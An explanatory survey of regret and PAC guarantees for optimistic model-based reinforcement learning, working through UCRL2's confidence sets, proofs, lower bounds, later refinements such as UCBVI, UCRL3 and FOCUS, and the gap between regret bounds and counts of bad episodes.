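# Regret and convergence guarantees for optimistic model-based reinforcement learning

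## What do these guarantees promise?

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an unfamiliar environment, estimates from the results how the environment responds, and uses that estimate to plan its next actions. Early plans tend to be poor because the estimate is poor. A regret guarantee is a theorem that bounds the total reward the agent loses while learning, compared with an agent that had the best plan from the start. For some algorithms, the bound grows more slowly than the number of trials, so the average loss per trial shrinks towards zero.

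In these theorems, the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the environment is in one of S states and the agent picks one of A actions. The probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. For a delivery robot, the state might be its position and battery charge, and the reward might be 1 when it delivers a parcel and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and its value is the total reward it earns on average.

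The agent does not know the transition probabilities, and often does not know the average rewards either. Its model is its estimate of them. The simplest model comes from counting. If an action led from one state to another in 7 of 10 tries, the estimated probability is 0.7.

Learning proceeds in episodes. In the most common setting, the agent follows one policy for H steps and then the environment resets to a starting state, so K episodes make T = KH steps.

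### Regret

Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, define regret for this setting as a sum over episodes:

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^{*} - V^{\pi_k}\right)$$

Here $V^{*}$ is the value of the best policy and $V^{\pi_k}$ is the value of the policy the agent used in episode k, both in the true environment. The difference in brackets is the episode's gap. If the best policy averages a total reward of 8 per episode and the agent's policy averages 5, the gap is 3, regardless of what the model predicted or how much reward the agent actually received in that episode.

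Some algorithms, such as UCRL2, run without resets. For UCRL2, *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) compares the reward collected in T steps with T times the best achievable long-run average reward. With or without resets, regret measures performance during learning. Much other work judges only the final policy, so two robots that learn equally good policies are rated the same even if one destroyed a hundred parcels while learning and the other destroyed two.

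An agent that never improves loses a fixed amount of reward per step, so its regret grows linearly with the number of steps, T. If regret is instead at most √T, the agent loses at most 100 in total over 10,000 steps, or 0.01 per step, and at most 1,000 over a million steps, or 0.001 per step. Regret is called sublinear when regret divided by T tends to zero. This ratio is the best average reward minus the agent's own, so the agent's average reward then approaches the best possible.

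A √T bound on total regret keeps growing with T, so it does not guarantee that the agent stops making mistakes. Average regret can also be small even if an occasional episode goes terribly. PAC bounds address this more directly by limiting the number of bad episodes. Constants matter too, because with rewards between 0 and 1, a bound of c√T is no better than the trivial bound T until T exceeds c².

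### How greedy planning fails

The obvious way to use a model is to fit it to the data and then plan as if it were true. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, call this certainty equivalence and describe it as standard engineering practice, since feedback often makes up for errors in the model. But it can go wrong in two ways, one more serious than the other.

A planner that relies on a learned model tends to choose plans the model overrates. Suppose there are a hundred plans, each truly worth 0.5, and the model's estimate of each has an independent normal error with standard deviation 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.75 on average, and the planner will pick that plan because of its error. This does no harm while all the plans are equally good, but if we add one truly worth 0.6, the planner will usually choose a worse plan whose value the model overestimates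 more.

Researchers call this model exploitation, and *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing learned models, treats it as the central vulnerability of the model-based approach. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some policy above another while the true environment ranks them the other way round. The paper proves that if the agent may use any policy, including those that change over time, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the environment does, or unless the model or the environment makes them all equally good. An exploitable model may still do little harm, because the definition counts any reversal, however small, even if the planner never encounters it. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tests a planner that revises its plan at every step, and found little difference between predicted and actual returns on one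 simulated pendulum task, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests that the short planning horizon and constant replanning explain this result.

The other failure is to dismiss a good option that looks bad at first. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give an example with two options. Option 1 always pays 0.5. Option 2 pays 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. The agent tries each once and then always takes the one with the higher average so far. With probability 1/4, option 2 pays 0 on its single try, and its average stays at 0 because the agent never picks it again. The agent then loses an average of 0.25 per step, so the expected regret over T steps is at least about T/16, which is linear.

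When an agent visits an overrated state, it gets data about that state, and the error shrinks if it refits the model. It doesn't try options it underrates, so it gets no data to correct those errors. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, give an exact condition for when this can make a greedy agent fail. They define a decoy as a false reward function that makes an inferior option look best but correctly predicts that option's reward. An agent that believes the decoy takes the inferior option, receives the reward it predicted, and so has no reason to revise its belief. They prove that, for any finite set of candidate reward functions, the greedy agent has sublinear regret, whatever data it starts with, if and only if the set contains no decoy for the true function. The result extends to episodic reinforcement learning.

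It is less clear how often the greedy agent gets stuck in practice. In their theorem, the probability of getting stuck is positive but may be tiny. Hardt and Recht point out that for some problems with rewards linear in the agent's observations, slight random changes to a worst case are enough to give the greedy agent sublinear regret.

A crude fix is to occasionally pick an option at random. This works, but it keeps trying options that the data have already shown to be bad. Foster and Rakhlin derive a best bound for it that grows like T^(2/3), compared with √T for the method described next.

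### Optimism

If overrating corrects itself and underrating does not, an agent should err on the high side. To do that, it needs to know how wrong its model might be. The confidence set contains every model that the data have not ruled out at a chosen error probability δ. For a single unknown average reward, it is an interval around the sample average. For an MDP, it contains every set of transition probabilities and rewards close enough to the observed frequencies, and the allowed distance shrinks as the number of visits grows.

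An optimistic agent evaluates each policy under the most favourable model in the set, then follows the policy with the highest value. Hardt and Recht note that this is commonly called "bet on the best". Either the policy performs about as well as hoped and the agent loses little, or it falls short and the shortfall is evidence against the model used to choose it.

A small example shows what this costs. Take away the states from an MDP, as Dai (2022) does in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, and what remains is a multi-armed bandit, a plain repeated choice between options. Let one option pay a known 0.5. The other is unknown to the agent and truly pays 0.2 on average. After n tries, the agent puts an error bar around the sample average with half-width

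$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta = 0.01$$

This comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of n independent rewards between 0 and 1 can stray from the true mean. The agent takes the unknown option as long as the top of its error bar is above 0.5. This example assumes that the sample average always equals the true mean, 0.2, to keep the arithmetic simple.

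| Tries so far | Half-width | Top of error bar | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.63 | 1 (the maximum) | unknown option |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.93 | unknown option |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.71 | unknown option |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.56 | unknown option |
| 29 | 0.302 | 0.502 | unknown option |
| 30 | 0.297 | 0.497 | known option |

The agent tries the bad option 30 times before dropping it. Each try adds 0.3 to the regret, for a total of 9. No planning method can avoid this regret entirely, because the agent cannot tell a 0.2 option from a 0.8 option without trying it.

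The 9 protects against the greedy agent's mistake. If the unknown option's true average reward were 0.8, the top of its error bar would stay above 0.5 as long as the bar contained the true value, and the agent would never drop the option. In Foster and Rakhlin's example, where one unlucky try was enough to put the greedy agent off for good, an optimistic agent with this error bar would need eleven failures in a row from the start, which has a probability of about one in four million.

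The example also shows where the square root comes from. If the unknown option is worse by Δ, the agent needs about 2.65/Δ² tries to find out and loses about 2.65/Δ in total reward. The loss is therefore larger when the options are nearly equal. For example, if the unknown option's true reward is 0.4, the agent needs about 265 tries and loses 26.5. But the agent cannot lose more than ΔT in T steps. The loss is largest when these two limits are equal, at Δ = √(2.65/T), where it is about 1.6√T. For a fixed Δ, the loss almost stops growing once the agent has told the options apart.

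However, the agent may need up to 118 tries, rather than 30, if the sample average runs high, even when the error bar holds. The formula also assumes that the number of tries is fixed in advance, but this agent checks the bar after every try, which gives many chances for the bar to be wrong. Foster and Rakhlin widen the bar until it holds for every option at every step simultaneously. For two options and 1,000 steps, their formula raises the 30 tries to about 440. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives a version in which the half-width is √(2 ln t / n) at step t. That bar widens slowly while an option is unused, so the agent occasionally returns to a dropped option. In the example, it would make about 154 tries in the first thousand steps and 307 in the first million.

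Researchers used optimism as a rule of thumb before they had theorems about it. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced E3, the first algorithm for general MDPs with a finite limit on the number of steps it needs. E3 sorts states into known and unknown and explicitly decides whether to exploit or explore. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) removed that decision by having the agent assume that anything unfamiliar gives the maximum reward. Auer and Ortner's UCRL algorithm, introduced in *Logarithmic Online Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning*, then replaced the line between known and unknown with error bars that shrink with each visit.

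These guarantees rest on assumptions that the bandit example easily meets but a real system may not. The error bars must be calibrated, meaning they contain the true value as often as their stated confidence level implies. The set of candidate models must include the real environment, an assumption known as realizability. Mistakes must be recoverable, so that the agent can still make a 31st choice after 30 bad ones. The optimistic plan must be feasible to compute, and Osband and colleagues warn that this may be intractable even when the error bars are good. The environment must also stay the same, or the agent's data will describe an option that no longer exists.

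## How does acting on an optimistic model correct its errors?

UCRL2 is the standard optimistic algorithm for a whole MDP. Jaksch and colleagues designed it for an agent that runs without resets and knows only the numbers of states and actions. The agent plans for the most favourable MDP in its confidence set and follows that plan until it has gathered enough new data to make a new one.

The regret bound depends on the diameter D. For each pair of states, some policy gets from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average, and D is the largest of these averages. If a delivery robot's longest journey is from the basement to the charging station, and the best route takes 40 steps on average, D is 40. If some journey is impossible, D is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

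### One cycle of UCRL2

Let n be the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, r̂ the average reward over those tries, and p̂ the observed frequency of each next state. At step t, the confidence set contains every MDP whose rewards r̃ and transition probabilities p̃ satisfy, for every state and action,

$$|\tilde r-\hat r|\le\sqrt{\frac{7\ln(2SAt/\delta)}{2n}},\qquad \sum_{s'}|\tilde p(s')-\hat p(s')|\le\sqrt{\frac{14\,S\ln(2At/\delta)}{n}}$$

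The reward condition is the error bar from the bandit example, widened to hold for every state and action at every step. The transition condition limits the total difference over all next states. It has an extra factor of S because it has to cover all 2^S possible groupings of the next states.

These error bars are wide. The table gives their size for an environment with six states and two actions at step 100,000, with δ = 0.05.

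| Tries of the action | Error bar, reward | Error bar, transitions | Probability the planner may move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.79 | 3.65 | all of it |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 50,000 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Two probability distributions can differ by at most 2 in total, so after 100 tries the transition condition still rules out nothing.

The agent now needs the best policy under the most favourable MDP in the set. Ordinary value iteration finds a good policy for one known MDP. It starts every state at value 0, then repeatedly resets each state's value to the best available sum of immediate reward and expected value of the next state. Extended value iteration also chooses the model:

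$$u_{i+1}(s)=\max_{a}\Big\{\tilde r(s,a)+\max_{\tilde p}\sum_{s'}\tilde p(s')\,u_i(s')\Big\}$$

Here r̃(s,a) is the top of the reward's error bar, and the inner maximum runs over all transition probabilities in the set. This maximum has a simple solution. The planner raises the probability of the highest-valued next state by half the error bar and takes the same amount away from the lowest-valued ones.

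Suppose that in 10,000 tries an action led to three states with frequencies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that their current values are 10, 6 and 0. The planner moves a probability of 0.18 from the worst state to the best, which changes the probabilities to 0.68, 0.3 and 0.02 and raises the expected value from 6.8 to 8.6. If some other state had a value of 12, the planner would move the 0.18 there instead, even though the action had never led there.

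The planner sorts the states by value once per iteration and then performs on the order of S operations for each state and action. Each iteration therefore takes at most on the order of S²A operations, even though the set contains infinitely many MDPs. The planner stops when the values of all states grow by the same amount per iteration, to within 1/√t. That common growth is the optimistic average reward, ρ̃.

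The agent then follows the resulting policy until it has visited some state-action pair as many times in this episode as in all earlier ones. At that point the pair's total count has doubled, and the agent replans. This rule allows at most SA·log₂(8T/SA) episodes in T steps. For six states and two actions, that is at most 232 policies in a million steps.

### The regret proof

The proof first shows that the confidence set almost always contains the true MDP, with a chance of failure at step t below δ/(15t⁶). With high probability, any failures therefore come very early, and Jaksch and colleagues show that they add at most √T to the regret. Planning tends to select whatever the model overestimates, but when the set contains the true MDP, the error bars hold for every state and action at once, so searching through more plans cannot produce an error larger than they allow.

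The planner maximizes average reward over all policies and all models in the set. If the true MDP is in the set, this search includes the best policy in the true MDP, so ρ̃ is at least the true optimum ρ*, up to the planning error of 1/√t. The agent's loss at a step is ρ* minus the average reward r of the action it takes. This is at most ρ̃ − r plus the planning error, a bound that doesn't involve the unknown ρ*. It remains to bound how much the model overestimates the average reward of the policy the agent is running, which is also the policy it is collecting data on.

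For a state s in which the policy takes action a, the value iteration equation splits the overrating into parts, again up to the planning error:

$$\tilde\rho-r=(\tilde r-r)+\sum_{s'}\big(\tilde p(s')-p(s')\big)u(s')+\Big(\sum_{s'}p(s')u(s')-u(s)\Big)$$

Here p is the true transition probability and u is the value the planner gave each state. The last bracket is the average change in value when the agent takes one real step. Along the agent's path, these changes nearly cancel because each step starts where the last one ended. Over the whole run, they add up to at most D per episode, plus random fluctuations on the order of D√T. The reward error r̃ − r is at most two error bars.

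That leaves the transition error, which dominates the bound. Its size depends on how much the values u differ between states, which is at most D. Suppose one state's value were more than D above another's. From the lower state, the agent could reach the higher one in at most D steps on average and then act as if it had started there. It would lose at most D in expected reward on the way, since the reward per step is at most 1. The lower state's value would therefore be within D of the higher one's, which contradicts the assumption. The argument holds in the optimistic model because the planner can always choose the true transitions, so reaching a state takes no longer on average there than in the real environment.

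Adding a constant to every value changes nothing, because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. We can therefore centre the values so that none is further than D/2 from zero. The optimistic and true probabilities each lie within one error bar of the estimate, so they differ by at most two. A visit to a state and action with n earlier tries then costs at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{14\,S\ln(2AT/\delta)}{n}}\cdot\frac{D}{2}=D\sqrt{\frac{14\,S\ln(2AT/\delta)}{n}}$$

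The rest is addition. The sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N is at most 2√N. UCRL2 updates its counts only when an episode ends, so the n in the formula can lag behind, but the doubling rule limits the lag and the factor only rises from 2 to about 2.41. The total is largest when the agent spreads its T steps evenly over all SA combinations of state and action, which gives a multiple of √(SAT). Multiplying by D√S gives DS√(AT). With the smaller terms and the constants, Jaksch and colleagues arrive at

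$$\text{Regret}(T)\le 34\,DS\sqrt{AT\ln(T/\delta)}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, for every starting state and every T above 1. By their account, the earlier guarantees for E3 and R-max translate into regret of order T^(2/3) at best.

The agent can lose a lot of reward only if its model is badly wrong about the states it is visiting, and each visit reduces how wrong the model can be. Halving the maximum loss per visit to a state-action pair takes four times as many visits to that pair. The maximum loss also depends on the diameter D, because a wrong prediction about one step can leave the agent D steps from where it planned to be.

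### What no algorithm can avoid

Jaksch and colleagues also prove a limit in the other direction. For any algorithm, there is an MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D in which the expected regret is at least

$$0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$$

The theorem requires at least ten states and ten actions, a diameter of at least 20·log_A S, and at least DSA steps.

The proof uses an environment made of about S/2 two-state machines connected by paths. Each machine gives a reward of 0 when it is off and 1 when it is on. Every action switches an off machine on with probability q = 4/D, except for one action on one machine, which has a slightly higher probability, q + ε. Once on, a machine switches off with probability q. The agent has to find the better action among roughly SA/4 candidates.

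To tell q + ε from q, the agent needs on the order of q/ε² tries of a candidate, so testing all candidates takes on the order of SA/(Dε²) steps. If ε is about √(SA/(DT)), the search takes all T steps. Until the agent finds the better action, it earns about 0.5 per step, while the best policy earns about εD/16 more. Over T steps, the loss is of order √(DSAT). A smaller ε would make the better action harder to find, but the agent would lose less reward per step by missing it.

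No planning method helps, because the environments with and without the special action produce almost the same observations. Randomising doesn't help either, since a randomised strategy is a random choice among deterministic ones. The theorem provides one bad environment for each algorithm and each T, so it doesn't imply that every environment is this hard.

The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √(DS), along with constants and a logarithm. With ten states, ten actions, a diameter of 20 and a trillion steps, UCRL2's upper bound on the average loss per step is 0.12 (at δ = 0.05), while the lower bound is less than a millionth. √(DS) accounts for only a factor of 14 in that gap, and the constants and the logarithm account for the rest.

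Jaksch and colleagues conjectured that the lower bound has the right dependence on S and D. A competing lower bound, published in 2009 with the REGAL algorithm, placed a closely related diameter outside the square root. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) found that standard proof techniques do not support the 2009 bound, and conjectured that some algorithm can achieve regret of order √(DSAT).

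### Closing the gap

The UCRL2 proof is loose in two places. First, it bounds the error in the whole distribution over next states, when it only needs to bound the error in the expected value of the next state. This makes the regret bound larger by a factor of √S. Second, it allows the value to change by D at every step. An agent that has just lost D in value usually needs many steps to regain it before it can lose that much again, so the variances of these changes add up to order DT over T steps, not the D²T that the proof allows for. This makes the bound larger by a further factor of √D.

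Researchers first removed both factors for fixed-length episodes. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced UCBVI, which applies error bounds directly to the value function. Its regret is of order √(HSAT), up to logarithmic terms, which matches the lower bound for that setting once T is at least H³S³A and SA is at least H. With ten states, ten actions and ten steps per episode, the first condition requires at least ten million steps, or a million episodes.

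Without resets, the problem stayed open for longer. Bourel, Maillard and Talebi (2020), in *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the episodic proofs rely heavily on the fixed episode length. Using error bars that narrow when outcomes vary little gave a partial improvement. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (2020) proves a bound of order √(DΓSAT) for the resulting algorithm, UCRL2B, where Γ is the largest number of next states that any action can lead to. In a corridor where the robot can only stay put or move one place, Γ is at most 3. In the worst case, Γ equals S and the bound again has the extra factor of √S.

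UCRL2 also has a practical problem. Bourel and colleagues report that in experiments it has a long burn-in, a period before any visible learning, even in simple environments. They attribute this to loose error bars and to a planner that considers transitions to every state, including ones the action never leads to. Their algorithm, UCRL3, puts a separate, tighter error bar on each transition probability and plans mainly with transitions the agent has observed. If it ignored all the others, the plan might no longer be optimistic, so it adds unseen next states back until the rest can make little difference.

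The resulting bound replaces much of the dependence on D with a dependence on local diameters. The local diameter of a state is the longest time the fastest policy needs to travel between any two states that the agent could reach from it in one step. If the model mispredicts a step, the agent still lands in one of these neighbouring states, so the reward lost depends on how far apart they are. Bourel and colleagues calculated the difference for RiverSwim, a standard test in which the agent swims against a current along a chain of states.

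| States | Diameter | Largest local diameter | UCRL2 factor | UCRL2B factor | UCRL3 factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14.7 | 6.7 | 125 | 39 | 30 |
| 20 | 61.4 | 6.7 | 1,736 | 149 | 95 |
| 100 | 328.1 | 6.7 | 46,394 | 775 | 408 |

Each factor in the table multiplies √(T ln(T/δ)) in that algorithm's regret bound, with constants omitted. UCRL2B's factor also grows slowly with T, and the table gives its value at T = 100. With the constant of 34 included, UCRL2's bound for six states falls below the trivial bound of T only after about 410 million steps.

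In simulations, UCRL3 had lower regret than UCRL2, UCRL2B and another variant on RiverSwim, two grid worlds and a random environment with 100 states. Its burn-in was about a tenth as long as UCRL2's. These problems are small, but the results suggest that much of UCRL2's poor performance comes from loose error bars and crude planning rather than from optimism itself. They don't contradict the lower bound, because the local and global diameters are equal in the environment used to prove it.

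*Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis, 2019) had already announced a complete solution. It presented an algorithm, UCRL-V, with a proof that its regret is of order √(DSAT), up to logarithms, in any environment with a finite diameter. The leading constant in the bound is 1,024. UCRL-V puts a variance-based error bar on the probability of every subset of next states. There are 2^S subsets, but the planner only has to check S of them. UCRL-V also ends episodes sooner, once the relative growth in the counts, summed over all states and actions, reaches 1.

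Later researchers have given this result little attention. Bourel and colleagues leave UCRL-V out of their comparison of bounds. *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning* (2024) credits a different 2019 algorithm, Zhang and Ji's EBF, with closing the gap. Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, also name EBF as the only earlier method to reach the optimum, and present their own algorithm as the first practical one to do so. Both papers use a stricter optimum than √(DSAT), so their statements do not contradict the UCRL-V theorem. Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, cites UCRL-V only as an example of work that assumes a finite diameter.

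None of this identifies an error in the UCRL-V proof, and omission is weak evidence against a theorem. But *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (2019), the paper on EBF, describes a mistake in a 2017 proof that claimed to remove the same factor of √S. The UCRL-V result is best treated as unconfirmed.

Boone and Zhang reach the stricter optimum, which replaces D with the bias span, the largest difference in long-run total reward between two starting states. The span is never larger than D and can be far smaller. They found that the choice of confidence set matters little if the planner also uses the data to estimate differences in value between states.

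### Burn-in costs and variance

Boone and Zhang's bound has a second term that grows slightly more slowly than √T but has a much larger factor in front, so the optimal rate appears only once the leading term has overtaken it. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) shows that, up to constants and logarithms, this requires T to exceed S⁴⁰A²⁰ times the tenth power of the span. With a span of 10, six states and two actions, that is about 10⁴⁷ steps. The proof establishes that the optimal rate is achievable in theory, but even in this small example the guarantee takes effect only after more steps than any agent could run.

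Zamir and colleagues reduce this burn-in to the square of the span times S³A, or about 43,000 steps in the same example. If the agent knows the span in advance, the burn-in drops to the span times S³A, or about 4,300 steps. These figures also leave out constants and logarithms, so the actual burn-in is longer in both cases.

The FOCUS algorithm estimates transition probabilities from counts and replans when a count doubles, as UCRL2 does. It adds a bonus to the estimated value of each action instead of searching over a set of models. The bonus is large when the agent has rarely tried the action or when the values of the next states vary a lot. FOCUS also caps how much the values of different states can differ.

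The regret bound then depends on how random the environment is. Zamir and colleagues measure this by the total variance

$$\text{Var}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\operatorname{Var}_{s'\sim p(\cdot|s_t,a_t)}\big[V^{*}(s')\big]$$

Here V*(s′) is the value of the next state under the best policy, with a very slight discount on future rewards. The leading term in the regret is √(SA·Var). In the worst case, Var is on the order of the span times T, and the bound matches the known optimum. In a deterministic environment, Var is zero, so the regret hardly grows with T, provided the agent knows a reasonable upper bound on the span.

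This makes sense because an agent in a deterministic environment needs to see each transition only once. UCRL2's analysis doesn't benefit from this, because after a thousand tries its error bars are just as wide for an action that always led to the same state as for one with scattered outcomes. *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning in MDPs* (2018) had already included variance in a regret bound for KL-UCRL, another relative of UCRL2. According to Zamir and colleagues, that bound still grows like √T in deterministic environments because of an extra term of order D√T.

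Zamir and colleagues prove that no algorithm without prior knowledge of the span can guarantee regret with both the optimal leading term and a fixed additional term that grows more slowly than the square of the span. They construct two environments with very different spans and show that no single algorithm can meet such a guarantee in both. Without this knowledge, the basic bound for FOCUS also keeps a term of order √(SAT) in deterministic environments. Zamir and colleagues suggest removing this term by first using some steps to estimate the diameter, which works when the diameter is finite.

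### Regret in one fixed environment

The √T bounds cover the hardest environment for each T, and in the lower-bound construction the better action becomes harder to detect as T grows. In a fixed environment the gaps between policies stay the same, so regret can grow much more slowly. Jaksch and colleagues show that UCRL2's expected regret then grows like D²S²A·ln(T)/g, where g is the difference in average reward between the best and second-best policies.

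Boone finds the exact rate. For any environment M with a finite diameter, his algorithm has expected regret K(M)·ln T plus terms that grow more slowly than ln T. An earlier theorem by Boone and Maillard shows that no algorithm can do better in one environment without doing much worse in others. The constant K(M) is the solution to an optimisation problem:

$$K(M)=\inf_{\mu}\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\Delta(s,a)\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(M(s,a)\,\|\,M'(s,a)\big)\ge 1\ \text{ for every confusing } M'$$

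A confusing model M′ agrees with the true environment on the states and actions that the best policies keep visiting, but has a different best policy. An agent that took only the best actions would therefore never discover that M′ was false. The KL term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how quickly data from a state and action would rule out M′. Δ(s,a) is the long-run loss from taking that action once, and μ(s,a) is how many times the agent takes it, in units of ln T, where μ must be a visiting pattern that the transitions permit. So K(M) is the smallest total loss, in units of ln T, with which the agent can rule out every confusing model.

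In the bandit example, if the bad option pays 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, the formula gives about 36 tries of the bad option in a thousand steps and 72 in a million. The textbook rule with the slowly widening error bar needs about four times as many.

Boone's algorithm reaches this rate without using optimism. It estimates K(M), uses the estimate to decide which inferior actions to test and how often, and otherwise follows the policy that looks best. K(M) can jump when the transition probabilities change only slightly, so Boone has to smooth the problem before solving it from data. The theorem describes only the limit of large T. It doesn't quantify the terms that grow more slowly than ln T, which may dominate for any practical number of steps.

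## How many bad episodes does a regret bound allow?

A limit on total regret also limits how many episodes can go badly. Suppose the regret after K episodes is at most C√K, and N of those episodes have a gap above ε. These N episodes alone add at least εN to the regret, so

$$N\le\frac{C\sqrt{K}}{\varepsilon}$$

With C = 50 and ε = 1, this allows 5,000 bad episodes in the first 10,000 (a half) and 50,000 in the first million (a twentieth). The formula allows every one of the first 2,500 episodes to be bad.

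This is only an upper bound, and the agent may have far fewer bad episodes. A lower bound on regret shows that some are unavoidable, but it guarantees surprisingly few. If no gap exceeded ε, the regret over K episodes would be at most εK. A lower bound of c√K therefore implies a gap above ε only while c√K > εK, which means K < c²/ε². With c = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is K < 100. From K = 100 on, gaps no larger than ε can account for all the regret that the lower bound requires.

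### Counting UCRL2's bad steps

For UCRL2, Jaksch and colleagues prove a sharper count than this division gives. UCRL2's episodes vary in length, so they count steps. They call an episode ε-bad if the reward collected in it falls short of the best long-run average by more than ε per step. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, the number of steps the agent spends in ε-bad episodes up to step T is

$$L\le\frac{34^2\,D^2S^2A\,\ln(T/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

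The proof follows the regret proof but adds up losses only over the bad episodes. Those episodes contain L steps rather than T, so their total loss is at most 34·DS√(LA ln(T/δ)). By definition, that loss is also at least εL. Combining the two bounds and solving for L gives the theorem. This bound on L grows like ln T, whereas dividing the regret bound by ε gives one that grows like √T.

The table shows this calculation for the earlier example of ten states, ten actions and a diameter of 20, with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. The second column is the regret bound divided by ε, without accounting for episodes that beat the best average by luck.

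| Steps | Bad steps allowed by the regret bound | Bad steps allowed by the sharper count | Lost reward forced by the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | all | all | 6.7 × 10⁴ |
| 10¹² | all | all | 6.7 × 10⁵ |
| 10¹³ | 3.9 × 10¹² | 1.5 × 10¹² | 2.1 × 10⁶ |
| 10¹⁵ | 4.2 × 10¹³ | 1.7 × 10¹² | 2.1 × 10⁷ |

The regret bound only improves on the trivial bound of T after about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ steps, and the sharper bound on the number of bad steps only falls below the total number of steps after about 1.4 × 10¹². At a thousand steps per second, that would take about 140 days for the first and 45 years for the second. After 10¹³ steps, up to 15% of all steps may still have been bad.

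The last column gives the √(DSAT) lower bound on expected loss in the hardest environment of this size. If every step that lost anything lost the maximum of 1, fewer than one step in a million would be affected over a trillion steps. The loss can also be spread across many steps. In the proof's environment, an agent that never finds the better action but otherwise plays well loses less than a millionth per step.

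The theorem permits more than a million times as many bad steps as anyone has shown to be necessary. Some of this gap comes from loose constants. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, tested several algorithms on random environments with three actions, ten steps per episode and between 5 and 200 states. Three of the algorithms, MoRMax, Delayed Q-learning and UCFH, wait for a set amount of data before they change their policy. With the amounts that their proofs prescribe, none of them would have changed its policy in 10 million episodes, even with five states. To get them to learn at all, Dann and colleagues cut these amounts by a factor of a thousand for MoRMax and Delayed Q-learning and a million for UCFH, which voids the guarantees. Bourel and colleagues attribute the long burn-in of UCRL2, a different algorithm, to a similar cause, overly wide error bars.

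### Mistakes that never stop

Even with better constants, a regret bound doesn't distinguish a few severe mistakes from many slight ones. An agent could already know the best policy but still use one with a gap of 1 in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After K episodes it has done this about √K times, so its regret is about √K, which is as good as the usual theorems guarantee, even though it never stops making the same mistake. Dann and colleagues prove that any regret bound that grows without limit, however slowly, allows such an agent. They point out that in a medical setting, an algorithm with optimal regret could give the worst available treatment to infinitely many patients.

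Most regret bounds also hold only with probability 1 − δ. An agent that with probability δ uses a bad policy in every episode still satisfies the bound, even though its expected regret is linear.

A PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound directly limits the number of bad episodes. For a chosen ε and δ, it guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that the number of episodes with a gap above ε stays below a fixed limit, however long the agent runs. The limit may grow only polynomially with S, A, H, 1/ε and ln(1/δ).

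The PAC bound rules out the agent that errs in every square-numbered episode, but it doesn't limit the number of episodes with gaps below ε. An agent with a gap of ε/2 in every episode satisfies the bound and has linear regret. This happens in practice because many PAC algorithms stop learning once they find a policy within ε of the best.

If we know the number of episodes K in advance, we can choose ε to minimize the regret bound. Suppose the PAC bound allows B/ε² bad episodes, each losing at most H. The regret is then at most HB/ε² + εK. The best ε is of order 1/K^(1/3) and gives a regret bound of order K^(2/3), which grows faster than √K.

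Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound and sublinear expected regret for small ε, even with only two options.

The proof compares two bandits. In both, option 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.55. Option 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 in the first bandit and 0.6 in the second. In the first bandit, taking option 2 is a mistake with a gap of 0.05, so an agent with a PAC bound for some smaller ε must, with some probability β, take it at most N times. Each result of option 2 is at least 0.8 times as likely in the second bandit as in the first, and option 1 is the same in both. So with probability at least 0.8^N·β, the same agent also takes option 2 at most N times in the second bandit, where it is the better option. It then loses 0.05 on all but at most N steps, so its expected regret is linear.

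This event's probability, 0.8^N·β, can be tiny, and a high-probability regret bound can include it in δ, so the regret bound doesn't conflict with a PAC bound. But to keep its expected regret sublinear, an agent has to return to every option repeatedly. UCRL2 and UCBVI do this because their error bars contain the logarithm of the total number of steps or episodes, like the slowly widening bar in the bandit example. The same logarithm makes the limit on UCRL2's bad steps grow with T.

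### Counting at every threshold

Dann and colleagues propose a stronger guarantee, uniform-PAC. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes with a gap above ε must stay below a bound polynomial in 1/ε, for all ε at once. An agent with a gap of ε/2 in every episode would meet the bound for ε but eventually exceed the bound for ε/4, so the gaps must tend to zero.

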